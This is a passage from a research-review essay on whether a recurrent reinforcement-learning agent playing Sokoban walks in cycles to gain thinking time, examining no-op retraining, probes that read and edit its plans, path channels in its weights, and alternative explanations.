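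The team predicted that if the agent circles because its plan isn't good enough yet, it would use no-ops to gain time to plan once they were available. They also predicted that the total amount of stalling would stay the same, because every step is still penalized and a quick solution still earns the most reward.

To measure this, they counted the steps per episode that belonged to cycles, including no-ops. A no-op counts as a cycle of one step, while a walking cycle takes at least two, so counting steps gives a fairer comparison than counting cycles.

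The analysis excluded cycles that happened after the last time a box reached a target. Otherwise the result would depend largely on the time limit, because agents cycle aimlessly on unsolvable levels. An agent that fails 35% of levels and cycles for 80 steps in each would add 28 steps to its average per episode, far more than it would plausibly spend deliberating.

The exclusion isn't perfect. If an agent ruins a level with one box and then places two others, any aimless walking in between still counts. If an agent thinks hard after placing its second box but never places a third, that thinking doesn't count.

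### No-ops replace walking

Both predictions roughly held. The networks used more no-ops as the penalty for them fell, while the total number of steps in cycles stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. The share of medium levels solved fell from 70% to 60%. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that most cycles are deliberate and that a small fraction may be accidental.

The total stayed roughly constant because the networks walked in circles less as they used more no-ops. If no-ops had only been a less penalized way to pass the time, the networks would probably have added them to their usual walking, and the total would have risen. The result agrees with the earlier finding that thinking steps can stand in for most cycles, and it adds that the network learns to make the substitution by itself when doing so loses less reward.

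It is harder to conclude that the agent stalls in order to compute, because an agent that stalls for any other reason also has an incentive to choose the action with the smaller penalty. A network that walks back and forth only because it is undecided would also learn to stand still, which would produce the same rise in the average number of no-ops.

The switch was also gradual. An agent that waited only to compute, and had learned its task perfectly, would use no-ops for all of its waiting as soon as their penalty dropped to 0.09, because walking would give it no extra benefit. But over a two-step wait, using no-ops reduces the total penalty by only 0.02, which is hard to learn from when the difference between solving and failing a level is hundreds of times larger. With a no-op penalty of 0.05, the reduction is 0.10, so one would expect a clearer shift, whatever the agent's reason for waiting.

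A network trained with its own no-op allows some better tests. One is to forbid no-ops after training and make the network take its next most likely action instead. If the no-ops were giving it time to plan, it should either fail more levels or go back to walking in circles. If they were only a way to dither at a lower penalty, forbidding them should do little harm. Another test is to record when the no-ops happen, which a per-episode average can't show. No-ops just before irreversible pushes, on levels where the network's first plan is wrong, would be good evidence for deliberation.

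### Should cheaper waiting produce more of it?

The prediction that total stalling stays constant is a little odd, because an agent that weighs the benefit of thinking against its cost should think more when that cost is halved. One could take a constant total as evidence that the agent doesn't respond to the cost at all.

The worked example from the first section suggests otherwise. With a step cost of 0.1, one step of waiting has to raise the chance of solving the level by 3.1 percentage points to break even. If the no-op costs 0.05 and nothing else changes, this falls to 2.3 points. But the lower no-op cost also raises the return from a failed level. In the example, the agent ruins the level by step 15 and can spend the remaining 105 steps standing still at half the usual step cost. Its return from failing rises from −1.79 to −0.78, which shrinks the gap between solving and failing from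 6.33 to 5.32 and raises the break-even gain back to 2.8 points.

The lowest no-op cost in the experiment makes waiting only slightly more attractive than before, so even an agent that responds to costs should keep its total waiting roughly constant. On levels that the agent would otherwise certainly fail, a gain of one point is more than enough to justify a step of waiting at either cost. The experiment mainly changes which kind of waiting has the lower cost. It hardly changes whether waiting is worthwhile, so it has little power to show whether a step cost encourages or discourages deliberation.

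### Ten points fewer levels

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a fall from 70% to 60% of levels solved as similar performance, which seems generous. The share of failed levels rises by a third, from 30% to 40%, and the 10-point drop is more than twice the 4.7 points that forced thinking steps add to the original network.

The original network's progress gives a rough yardstick. It solved 66.6% of medium levels after 500 million steps and 70.4% after a billion. Retrained networks that solve 70% after 800 million steps have therefore kept up with it, while those that solve 60% are behind where it was 300 million steps earlier. (The comparison is rough because the learning rate shrinks over the course of a run, so a finished run of 800 million steps isn't the same as a longer run interrupted at that point.)

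Adding a fifth action might make learning harder, but every retrained network had it, so this can't explain a decline as the penalty for doing nothing shrinks. The smaller penalties for failure just described are a more likely explanation, since they reduce how much a network gains by solving a level rather than failing.

Reducing the no-op penalty may also slow early learning. An untrained agent solves almost nothing, and the easiest way for it to lose less reward is to stop moving. With a discount factor of 0.97, an agent that stands still for 120 steps loses about 3.2 in discounted reward at the full penalty and 1.6 at half the penalty. It also rarely pushes a box onto a target, so it has fewer successes to learn from. These networks got past that stage, because they eventually solved most levels, but it could have taken up a good part of their training. The number of no-ops during the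 first hundred million steps would show whether this happened.

Whatever its cause, the fall is some evidence against the pacing hypothesis, because the networks that stood still most were not the best at solving levels. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the published averages don't rule out that these networks planned less well for some other reason and that their no-ops still helped.

The fall also affects the main measurement. Cycles count only until the agent places its last box, which happens earlier in a level that it fails after placing two boxes than in one that it solves. Networks that fail more often therefore have fewer steps in which a cycle can count. This may explain part of the slight decrease in cycle steps, and stalling per counted step may even have increased.

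Three networks per no-op cost is also a small sample. Even if all three networks at 0.05 used more no-ops than all three at 0.1, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in twenty. A steady rise across four costs is stronger evidence than a comparison of the two extremes, so the increase in no-ops is probably real. The flat total is less certain, because variation among the three networks at each cost could hide a fairly large difference. The error bars run from the lowest to the highest of the three, so they give only a rough idea of how a fourth network would behave.

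### Nobody changed the price of moving

In all of these networks a move cost 0.1, so the experiment can't show what happens when every step becomes cheaper or free.

Another possible approach is to compare existing agents, since teams have reported different step costs for Sokoban. Weber and colleagues used 0.1, as did Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. Guez and colleagues report 0.01, as do Bush and colleagues. The reported difference is considerable. The best agents that Weber and colleagues trained needed about 50 steps to solve a level, so the penalty per level would total 5 at the higher rate, half the bonus for finishing, and only 0.5 at the lower one.

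| | Guez and colleagues | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported step cost | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Discount factor | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| What the network sees | Drawn image, 80 × 80 pixels | One coloured pixel per square | Seven-number code per square |
| Networks in the waiting test | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium levels in the test | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
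| Effect of forced waiting on levels solved | About +5 points | +4.7 points | Increase |

The planning effect is nearly the same in the first two columns, even though the reported step costs differ by a factor of ten. If the figures are right, a network can learn to use extra time under either cost. The size of the cost may still matter, because the teams also used different inputs and training settings, which could have offset its effect.

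The first two costs may actually have been the same. The 0.01 may be a mistake, since the same appendix gives 0.01 as the step penalty in a separate navigation task. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues learned from the original team that some parameter counts in the 2019 paper were typos, but they don't mention asking about the step cost. Their DRC(3,3) learned at a rate compatible with the published curve, which could mean that both teams used 0.1 or that the step cost matters little for learning.

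Even a perfectly controlled comparison of these two costs might find no difference, because at a discount factor of 0.97, a step of waiting must bring almost the same gain to be worthwhile under either one. The planning effect also doesn't measure how often an agent chooses to pause.

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied allows a slightly better comparison. It could choose not to move, and that action had the same step cost as any other, 0.01. Its no-ops and cycles could be compared with those of the retrained networks with a no-op at 0.1, since both agents had a true per-step cost and a way to stand still. But Bush and colleagues' agent trained for only 250 million steps, less than a third as long, and a less practised agent may stall more for reasons unrelated to the step cost.

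A search found no study that trains the same recurrent agent with several movement penalties, including zero, and counts its pacing cycles. If the penalty makes hasty play rational, as Taufeeque and colleagues suggest it may, lowering it should make the agent more patient. But if the penalty mainly encourages thinking by making failure worse, lowering it should reduce pacing.

The study would need a wider range of step costs than the published ones, or a discount factor closer to 1, because with a discount factor of 0.97 the step cost barely affects whether waiting is worthwhile.

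Without a cost or discounting, a raw count of cycles would also include idle wandering, so the experimenter could repeat the waiting test at each cost and compare how many cycles disappear when the network gets time to compute first.

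## What the network computes while it waits

Waiting counts as deliberation only if the extra computation improves a plan and the agent then acts on that plan. Counting solved levels and cycles can't establish either, because these counts measure only the agent's behavior. Researchers have to read the plan from the hidden state to see whether it improves, and change it there to see whether it guides the agent.

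### Reading a plan and changing it

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. To look for one, they trained a probe that takes the 192 numbers the network stores for a single square and predicts whether a box will later move off that square, and in which direction. The probe is linear, so it only computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer. A model this simple can't solve Sokoban, so if it predicts the boxes' moves well, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to predict them.

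The team scored the probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted moves that are right) with recall (the share of actual moves the probe predicts). Accuracy would be misleading because boxes never cross most squares, so a probe that always predicted "no move" would usually be right. On hard levels the box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4%. It also predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

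A plan that a probe can read might still play no part in choosing actions. The team therefore changed the hidden state just enough for the probe to predict a different direction, and checked whether the agent acted accordingly. If h is the hidden state and p is the probe's list of weights for the desired direction, the smallest change that raises the sum p·h to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

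They also set the sums for the other directions to zero. The table compares this probe with three others.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will push | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
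| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average treats each alternative direction as a separate test. Some of these directions would make the level unsolvable, and the network seemed to resist them. For example, it would not push a box against a wall if the rest of its plan required moving the box away from the wall later. The best-case score therefore counts a success if at least one of the three alternatives works without an obvious deadlock.

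The best-case score also counts the intervention as a success if any of three tries works. If each try independently had a 49.3% chance, at least one would work 87% of the time, so the rise to 82.5% doesn't show that deadlocks caused the failures. The average alone is good evidence that the plan matters, since editing one square's part of the hidden state redirected the agent about half the time. When the team stopped intervening, the network usually replaced a bad plan with a better one, so it evidently keeps recomputing the plan as it plays.

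Having a plan isn't by itself a sign of deliberation. A probe on the feedforward ResNet reached an F1 of 84.5%, nearly as high as on the DRC(3,3), but the ResNet's plan doesn't improve over successive steps, while the DRC's plan becomes longer and more accurate during thinking steps.

### Plans that improve with time

Bush and colleagues found the same improvement in the DRC(3,3) they had trained separately. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores in memory for a square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. In the middle layer, the second probe had F1 scores of 91% to 93% for the four push directions. A similar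 probe given the board instead of the layer's memory scored between 0% and 31%, so the probes were not computing the plan themselves.

Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The probes' F1 score rose over the ticks in all three layers.

A rising F1 doesn't necessarily mean a better plan, because F1 measures agreement with what the agent goes on to do. An agent that settled on a bad plan and stuck to it would score well. Testing whether the plan improves requires looking at levels where the first plan is wrong and seeing what replaces it.

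Bush and colleagues built such levels by hand, 80 for each of several corridor lengths. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. The agent starts beside the first box and can push it straight onto the target, but this blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps at length 10 and three at length 14.

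In the levels with the longest corridors, the agent at first planned the fatal push. During the thinking steps, the probe showed a path growing backwards from the far box towards the entrance. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent pushed the first box out of the way. Here the extra time clearly improved the plan and changed an irreversible push. The levels are artificial, though, so they show that the network can do this but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

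In a related set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Instead of giving the agent more time, Bush and colleagues tried changing its plan by adding the probe's weights for "the agent will step into the corridor" to the hidden state at the entrance. With a suitable layer and strength, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. This had much the same effect as waiting, which is strong evidence that waiting helps by changing the plan.

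The most effective layer depended on the intervention. Adding the agent's path into the corridor worked very well in the middle layer. Adding the direction in which to push the first box out of the way worked well in the last layer, but in the middle layer it did no better than adding random numbers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the middle layer or just after it.

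They also tested whether they could make the agent follow a worse plan. They used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Each set had 25 designs in eight orientations. The intervention marked the squares on the short route as ones the agent or box would never use, and marked the start of the long route with the direction to take. It succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

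| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Middle | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random probes also succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, though their results varied widely. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the hidden state along the short route, regardless of what is added to it. Disturbance alone can't explain the results for box routes in the last layer, where the trained probes succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random ones hardly ever did.

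Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps. Copies with more readable plans benefited more from thinking, and the correlation was strong. The benefit also rose with the amount by which the plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks. Both correlations are weaker evidence than the interventions, because almost any two abilities that grow during training will correlate with each other.

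### How the network builds a route

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025, now titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced part of this process through the weights of the DRC(3,3) that paces. Each layer's output has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. The team inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them store paths. Some are active on squares from which a box will move down, others on squares from which a box will move right, and so on.

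Some path channels cover moves in roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second move until the first box has passed, and then the network transfers it to a short-term channel.

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the team replaced the contents of all 59 at each step with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Most of the useful information that the network carries between steps is therefore in the path channels, so a thinking step would have to contribute there.

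The network builds a path using several processes that run at the same time. The encoder starts short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Small blocks of weights, which the team calls plan-extension kernels, then lengthen each segment by copying its activity to the next square. Some kernels continue the segment in a straight line and others add a turn. The kernels work forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and stop when they reach a target or an obstacle.

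A path that runs into a wall gets a negative value there. The same kernels carry that value back along the path, weakening or erasing the path. When a box could leave a square in more than one direction, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains active.

Suppose that a target lies below and to the right of a box, with open floor between them. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the channels in such a level:

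1. By the second tick of the first step, the beginnings of both routes are visible. On the box's square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong.
2. Over the next few ticks, the kernels extend both routes from the box and from the target, and add the turns.
3. On the third tick of the second step, "down" wins on the box's square. The channels for "down" reinforce themselves slightly more than those for "right", which breaks the tie.
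4. During the third step, the losing route fades and the route that goes down first remains.

When the team removed the weights that connect the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active and the network never chose between them.

Other channels turn the box's route into moves for the agent. They copy each push to the square behind the box, where the agent has to stand, and find a path to that square from the agent's current position. Another group of channels picks the next move. After each move, the new observation erases the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

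Extra time helps because each pass through a layer can extend a path by only one square, and the network makes nine such passes per step. On a 20 × 20 level, paths grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. Longer corridors should therefore need more thinking steps, as Bush and colleagues found with their own agent.

The network is limited not only by time but also by the activity in its channels, which fades as a path gets longer. On a series of large zigzag levels, the network failed at every size from 16 × 16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it took. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25.

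The team trained four more networks from different random seeds and found similar channels and kernels in them, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. In the original network, the competition between directions appeared within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. All five networks trained with a step cost of 0.1. Bush and colleagues' agent also developed readable plans with a reported step cost of 0.01, which suggests that such plans don't depend on the higher cost.

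### Whether this is search

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several candidate plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. Researchers have disagreed about whether the DRC does this.

Bush and colleagues think the agent plans, and compare its method to a bidirectional search that extends many paths in parallel. Their evidence comes mostly from watching plans form in levels they designed. In some, the agent first plans a short route for a box, then switches to a longer one when the short route turns out to be impossible. In others, it plans to push two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them. It also finds a new route when the researchers add a wall during an episode. When they remove a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switches to it in some levels but not in others.

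Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They saw it revise plans, but they did not find competing plans in the hidden state at the same time or a mechanism for comparing them. One of their probes recovered at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's value estimate, V, from a layer's whole hidden state. Probes on single squares did much worse, and the team saw no sign that these probes were picking up the values of different plans. The weak link between thinking time and the effort of A* is also evidence against search, although they note that the network could be searching with a different heuristic.

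The 2025 study shows two routes for one box in the hidden state at once, and a mechanism that keeps one and suppresses the other. It also shows the network backtracking in one large level. A path grew backwards from the target, went straight on at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction and weakened that branch, so the path could grow along the other branch and reach the box. When the team made the negative values positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

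They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure is partly expected, because negative values in short-term channels also come from the competition between directions.

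Taufeeque and colleagues now agree with Bush and colleagues that the network performs a kind of bidirectional search, and in their slides they call the strength of a path "sort of a value function". But path strength doesn't correspond to expected reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so an accurate value would be higher for the shorter of two routes to the same target. To test whether path strength follows this pattern, the team started the network with two nearly complete routes already in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of completion, and the shorter one when the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two.

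The network seems to prefer the route that connects first and most strongly. This is normally the shorter route, since paths grow at a limited speed, so the step cost plays no visible part in how the network compares routes. The step cost may still have shaped the mechanism during training by favoring short solutions, but discounting would also have favored them. The estimate V must reflect the cost of the remaining steps, and the team thinks the network probably computes it by counting the active squares in its path channels.

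Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what counts as a candidate plan. The network can generate several routes for a box, discard those that fail and select one. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions for a level. It largely handles each box separately, and the 2025 study doesn't explain how or when it switches between boxes.

The mechanism explains how the network finds a route for a box much better than it explains how the network detects that one box will block another. This gap is important because waiting seems to help mainly by correcting the order in which the agent places boxes. In the corridor levels, Bush and colleagues' agent can detect such blocking conflicts, but the weights responsible are still unknown. Deliberation doesn't require search, however, and the extra computation in these levels does improve a later choice.

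### The plan during a cycle

These results come from forced waiting and ordinary play. If the agent walks in circles to gain time, its plan should be poor when a cycle begins and improve during it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with the box-direction probe on hard levels.

| Measurement on hard levels | In cycles | At matched steps outside cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 of the plan at the start | 51.13% | 68.13% |
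| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Most cycles happen early in an episode, when plans are still short and inaccurate, so comparing them with all other steps would mainly compare the beginnings of episodes with the middles and ends. The team therefore paired each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle, equally far into a random episode. On medium levels, they took the comparison steps from levels without a cycle at that point, and the gains were 1.40 points per step in cycles and 0.84 in the comparison steps. The difference is clearer on medium levels than on hard ones because the margins of error are much smaller.

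The lower starting F1 suggests that the agent tends to circle when its plan is unfinished. This fits well with the pacing hypothesis, which holds that the agent circles because it needs more time.

The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a worse plan has more room to improve. A plan with an F1 of 51.13% is 48.87 points short of perfect, so a gain of 0.96 points closes 2.0% of the gap. A plan at 68.13% is 31.87 points short, so a gain of 0.60 points closes 1.9%. This comparison is rough, because the gains are averages over whole cycles and the F1 scores describe only their first steps. But the results would look much like these if every plan closed about 2% of its remaining gap per step, whatever the agent was doing.

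Pushing boxes also affects the measurements. When the agent pushes a box off a square, that move leaves the plan, so the plan gets shorter unless new squares replace it. Cycles contain few or no pushes, while some of the comparison steps must contain one. Pushes on two thirds of the comparison steps would be enough to produce the difference in growth, which is 0.66 squares per step. The true share is probably lower that early in a level, but pushes would still account for part of the difference.

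The distributions also overlap. Many cycle steps improved the plan no more than ordinary steps did, as expected if some cycles are accidental. A stricter comparison would match steps by the plan's current quality as well as by time, and leave out steps with a push.

The team directly changed the agent's plan in one small level that contains something like a cycle and has two equally good routes. Without this intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, walked back to its starting point and went left. When the team used the agent-direction probe to favour one route on the first step, the agent followed that route without the detour. Indecision had evidently caused the detour, but the agent needed no extra thinking time to decide, and more thinking couldn't have found a better route.

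Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle. Its F1 was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". They consider this not much better than guessing and conclude that the network probably doesn't represent whether the agent is in a cycle.

The probe found some information, since it scored more than twice as high as the constant guess. It may have missed some because it is linear and its training data left out the first five steps of each episode, when most cycles on medium levels begin. The task is also hard, because the right answer at the start of a cycle depends on whether the agent will later return to the same position.

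The network could have learned to pace even without representing that it is in a cycle. It would only need to avoid the boxes while its plan is unfinished, and the agent would then circle because it has nowhere else to go. The result does count against a more elaborate account in which the network enters a distinct waiting mode and keeps track of it. A more useful probe would try to predict, before the first push, whether the agent's current plan is about to fail, because selective waiting depends on that information.

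## Other explanations of the circling

The network's plan is poor when a cycle begins and improves as the agent walks, as we would expect if training taught the agent to delay its first push until it had computed more. But the agent might also circle because its plan changes after it sets off, its hidden state starts out empty, or it makes mistakes. The extra steps might also help without any planning, or only because wasting time is easy in Sokoban.

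Some of these explanations are direct alternatives to pacing. Others are compatible with the agent gaining computing time and differ only on what it computes, or on how far the result would extend beyond Sokoban.

### A plan that changes on the way

The agent could circle even if training taught it nothing about delay and it always takes the move that best fits its current plan. Early in a level, the plan is still changing. The agent may walk three squares towards one box, by which time a new plan starts with a box behind it. It then turns round and passes the square where it began, which completes a cycle, although it made none of these moves to gain time.

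This happens in the small level with two equally good routes, which has a single box next to a target. The agent goes three steps right before it returns and goes left. During those three steps, the probe that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained to predict the agent's moves shows a route growing towards the box. The agent turns back only once that route has connected.

Turning back only lowers the agent's return. If the routes were equally long at the start, the one on the right was six steps shorter by the time the agent turned, because the agent had already walked three squares of it and had to retrace them. The detour adds 0.6 in step penalties, and the extra discounting shrinks the final reward of 11 (1 for the box and 10 for the level) by about a sixth.

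In a similar level with two equally good routes for a box, the team could make the agent commit to one by editing the box's planned direction, but not by editing the agent's own. In a third, almost empty level, they imposed a winding route on a box for four steps. The agent followed it for those four steps, then switched to a route with fewer turns as soon as they stopped imposing it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights favour such routes, because the kernels that extend a path in a straight line are stronger than those that add a turn. So the network can revise a plan after it has begun to carry it out, and that is enough for indecision to produce a cycle.

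These levels don't show how often this mistake happens in ordinary play. The two-route level has one box and every training level has four, so training had little opportunity to remove it. Taufeeque and colleagues traced through the weights how the network chose between two equal routes for a box in one level, and it settled on one during the second step. If that is typical, indecision between routes for one box ends too soon to explain most cycles, since the median cycle starts at step 4. Indecision about which box to push first could last longer, but nobody has yet worked out how the network makes that choice.

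Thinking steps can't distinguish indecision from pacing, because they would prevent both kinds of cycle.

Retraining with a no-op is a slightly better test. If the agent's moves merely followed an unsettled plan, adding a no-op should change little, because the plan would still favor some move at every step. But the retrained networks replaced much of their walking with no-ops when no-ops carried a smaller penalty than moves. This is evidence against the simplest form of indecision, in which training has no influence on what the agent does before its plan settles. It doesn't rule out that the agent has learned to stand still while undecided.

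A no-op with the same penalty as a move could distinguish indecision from pacing better than one with a smaller penalty. An agent that needs six more steps of computation incurs the same penalty for six no-ops as for six moves, so it has no reason to switch. An undecided agent in the two-route level could stand still for three steps until its plan settled, and avoid the three steps back. Adding this no-op should therefore reduce the total number of wasted steps if the circling comes from indecision, but leave it about the same if the agent is pacing. Testing this would require a comparison with networks that have no no-op and the same 800 million steps of training. The published comparison is between networks that all have one.

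Reading the agent's plan at the moment a cycle begins would be easier. The cycle looks like indecision if the agent walks towards the box that its plan puts first and turns when the plan changes. It looks like delay if the agent walks somewhere that no part of its plan requires. Taufeeque and colleagues note in their summary that the trained networks and the code are public, so this test needs no new training.

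Even then, the two explanations may be hard to separate. Wandering that began as indecision could have survived training because the pushes that followed it were better. The test for deliberation is whether the extra steps improve a later choice. They sometimes can on medium levels, because the first plan may be fatal, but not in the two-route level, where both choices are equally good.

### An empty hidden state

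At the start of a level, the hidden state contains no information about the board. The agent still has to move, so its first few moves might be close to arbitrary until the hidden state gains that information. On this account, the early cycles are a side effect of those uninformed moves.

Information about the layout itself reaches the whole network quickly. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the encoder and the first set of filters together cover a 9 × 9 patch of the board, so each square receives information from about four squares away in the first pass. Every later pass adds one more square in each direction, including diagonally. The playable area is 8 squares wide, so nine passes are enough to carry information from any corner to any other within a single step.

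Building routes takes longer. At the speed paths grew on the 20 × 20 level, a box and a target 14 to 20 squares apart along the route would connect after about four steps, around when the typical cycle begins. This timing fits the start-up explanation rather well.

However, an empty hidden state can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden state is empty at the start of every level and most levels have no cycle. Something about the level must matter too, possibly the distance to the nearest box. An agent that starts five squares from a box can fill its hidden state on the way there, while an agent that starts beside one has to push or walk away. Start-up and pacing both predict more cycles when the agent starts beside a box, but pacing predicts them mainly where the available push would be a mistake, while start-up predicts them whether or not the push is good.

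Cycles that start late are a bigger problem for this explanation. The median and mean start times in the slides by Taufeeque and colleagues imply that the later half of the cycles start, on average, at step 12.6 or later. By then the network has made more than a hundred passes over the board, so an empty hidden state can't cause those cycles, though some of them probably come from levels the agent has already made unsolvable.

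The experiment that replaced individual cycles with thinking steps included both early and late cycles, and the thinking steps usually prevented the agent from cycling again immediately. Breaking down that result by when each cycle began would show whether thinking steps work equally well for late cycles.

Two interventions would test the start-up explanation more directly:

- Wipe the hidden state in the middle of a level. If an empty state causes cycles, the agent should start to circle again, even when the rest of the level is easy.
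- Train a new network with a few free thinking steps at the start of every level. Start-up cycles should then largely disappear, while an agent that paces should still circle on levels that need more computation than the free steps provide.

The start-up explanation also overlaps somewhat with pacing. Much of what fills the hidden state is the plan, so an agent that circles until the state is full also circles until it has a plan. The two explanations differ on whether training selected the circling because it helps the agent plan. If the start-up explanation is right, the agent would circle just as much even if its first plan never improved.

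### More layers, but no plan

A reader of the 2024 paper asked online whether the extra time might work like added depth in a feedforward network. Each additional step might extract more complex features of the current board, such as "this box is stuck behind that one", without considering any sequence of moves.

If this objection holds, we would have to drop the claim that the agent plans, but not the claim that it paces. An agent that circles to run more layers is still delaying an action to improve it, so it is still deliberating in the sense used here.

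Some results make the DRC look like a deeper version of an ordinary network. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared saved copies of the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet that solved the same share of ordinary levels, and found that the DRC was no better on harder levels. They call this counterintuitive, since one would expect a network that plans to have an advantage where planning is needed.

Two pairs of results from the training table in the second section illustrate the comparison:

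| Ordinary levels solved by both | ResNet, medium levels | DRC(3,3), medium levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95.4% | 50.0% | 47.9% |
| 97.9% | 59.4% | 66.6% |

The first pair fits the claim. In the second pair, the DRC is seven points ahead. But the ordinary test set has only 1,000 levels, so a score of 97.9% is uncertain by about plus or minus half a point, and the two networks could easily be less well matched than they look.

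The ResNet also builds its plan gradually. When the team trained probes on one layer at a time, the plan improved through the early and middle layers, up to an F1 of 63.9%. Successive layers within a step apparently refine the plan much as repeated computation across steps does.

Guez and colleagues compared these two sources of depth within the same architecture. Their DRC(9,1) has nine different layers that each run once per step. When trained on medium levels, it learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) at first, but after a billion steps it solved 94% of levels, compared with 91.5% for the DRC(3,3). On ordinary levels, the two ended up about equal. A network that runs a single layer nine times did less well. Repeating layers within a step is therefore not essential, although the DRC(9,1) has more parameters and still carries its hidden state from one step to the next.

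The layers' computations are evidence against the objection. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels that store the paths of boxes, which hold moves well in the future, and tested the effect on moves from a set of 10,000. In 86.3% of cases, they could make the agent take at least one of the alternative moves they tried to induce. The figure was about 99% for the channels that select the next action, but those channels only pass on a choice the network has already made.

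The same team also got a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. A fixed stack of feature detectors tuned to small boards probably wouldn't work on a board 16 times the area after such a simple change. A procedure that repeatedly extends a path by one square could work, provided the signal doesn't fade along the way.

The extra steps therefore act as extra layers, and those layers build and revise routes. Bush and colleagues tested whether the DRC's apparent planning was "merely a result of complex learned heuristics", and their interventions on another DRC also point to planning. Learned heuristics could still explain how the network detects that one box will block another, since nobody has traced that part of the process through the weights. The network might follow the consequences of each push, or it might recognise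 a bad pattern that appeared many times in training.

If the agent circles to run its layers more times, regardless of what they compute, it should circle less when each step provides more computation. A network that runs its layers six times per step instead of three would need about half as many extra steps. Training a few such networks and counting their cycles would test this explanation without requiring a definition of a plan.

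### A world that stands still

Hesitating does an agent little harm in Sokoban, because the board changes only when the agent moves, walking is reversible and everything is visible. One procedure also generated all the training levels. These facts support two different claims.

The weaker claim, that they let the agent delay with little penalty, is true and limits how far the finding extends. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) build a theory of learned thinking on the explicit assumption that the environment stays the same while the agent thinks. They consider this reasonable for board games and text generation, but problematic for tasks like driving, where waiting has consequences.

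Circling loses little reward, but that doesn't explain why agents do it. In the worked example from the first section, a two-step detour still lowers expected reward by about 0.37, so training should remove it unless it brings some benefit. Pacing requires a static world, so the world being static isn't a competing explanation.

The condition would be easy to vary, because Guez and colleagues also trained the DRC on MiniPacman and Boxworld. In MiniPacman, ghosts chase the player, and each ghost moves with a probability of 0.95 per step. In Boxworld, the agent can get irrecoverably stuck by opening the wrong box. If agents pace where delay carries little penalty and mistakes are permanent, they should pace in Boxworld but rarely in MiniPacman. Guez and colleagues ran their waiting test on the Sokoban networks, so the results don't show whether this prediction holds.

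The stronger claim is that something about these levels produces both the circling and the gain without any deliberation. Suppose the network learned to walk about whenever its hidden state resembles the one at the start of a level. Six thinking steps would stop this walking, because the hidden state would then resemble that of the sixth step instead of the first. The number of early cycles would fall just as it did in the experiment, even if the walking had never served any purpose.

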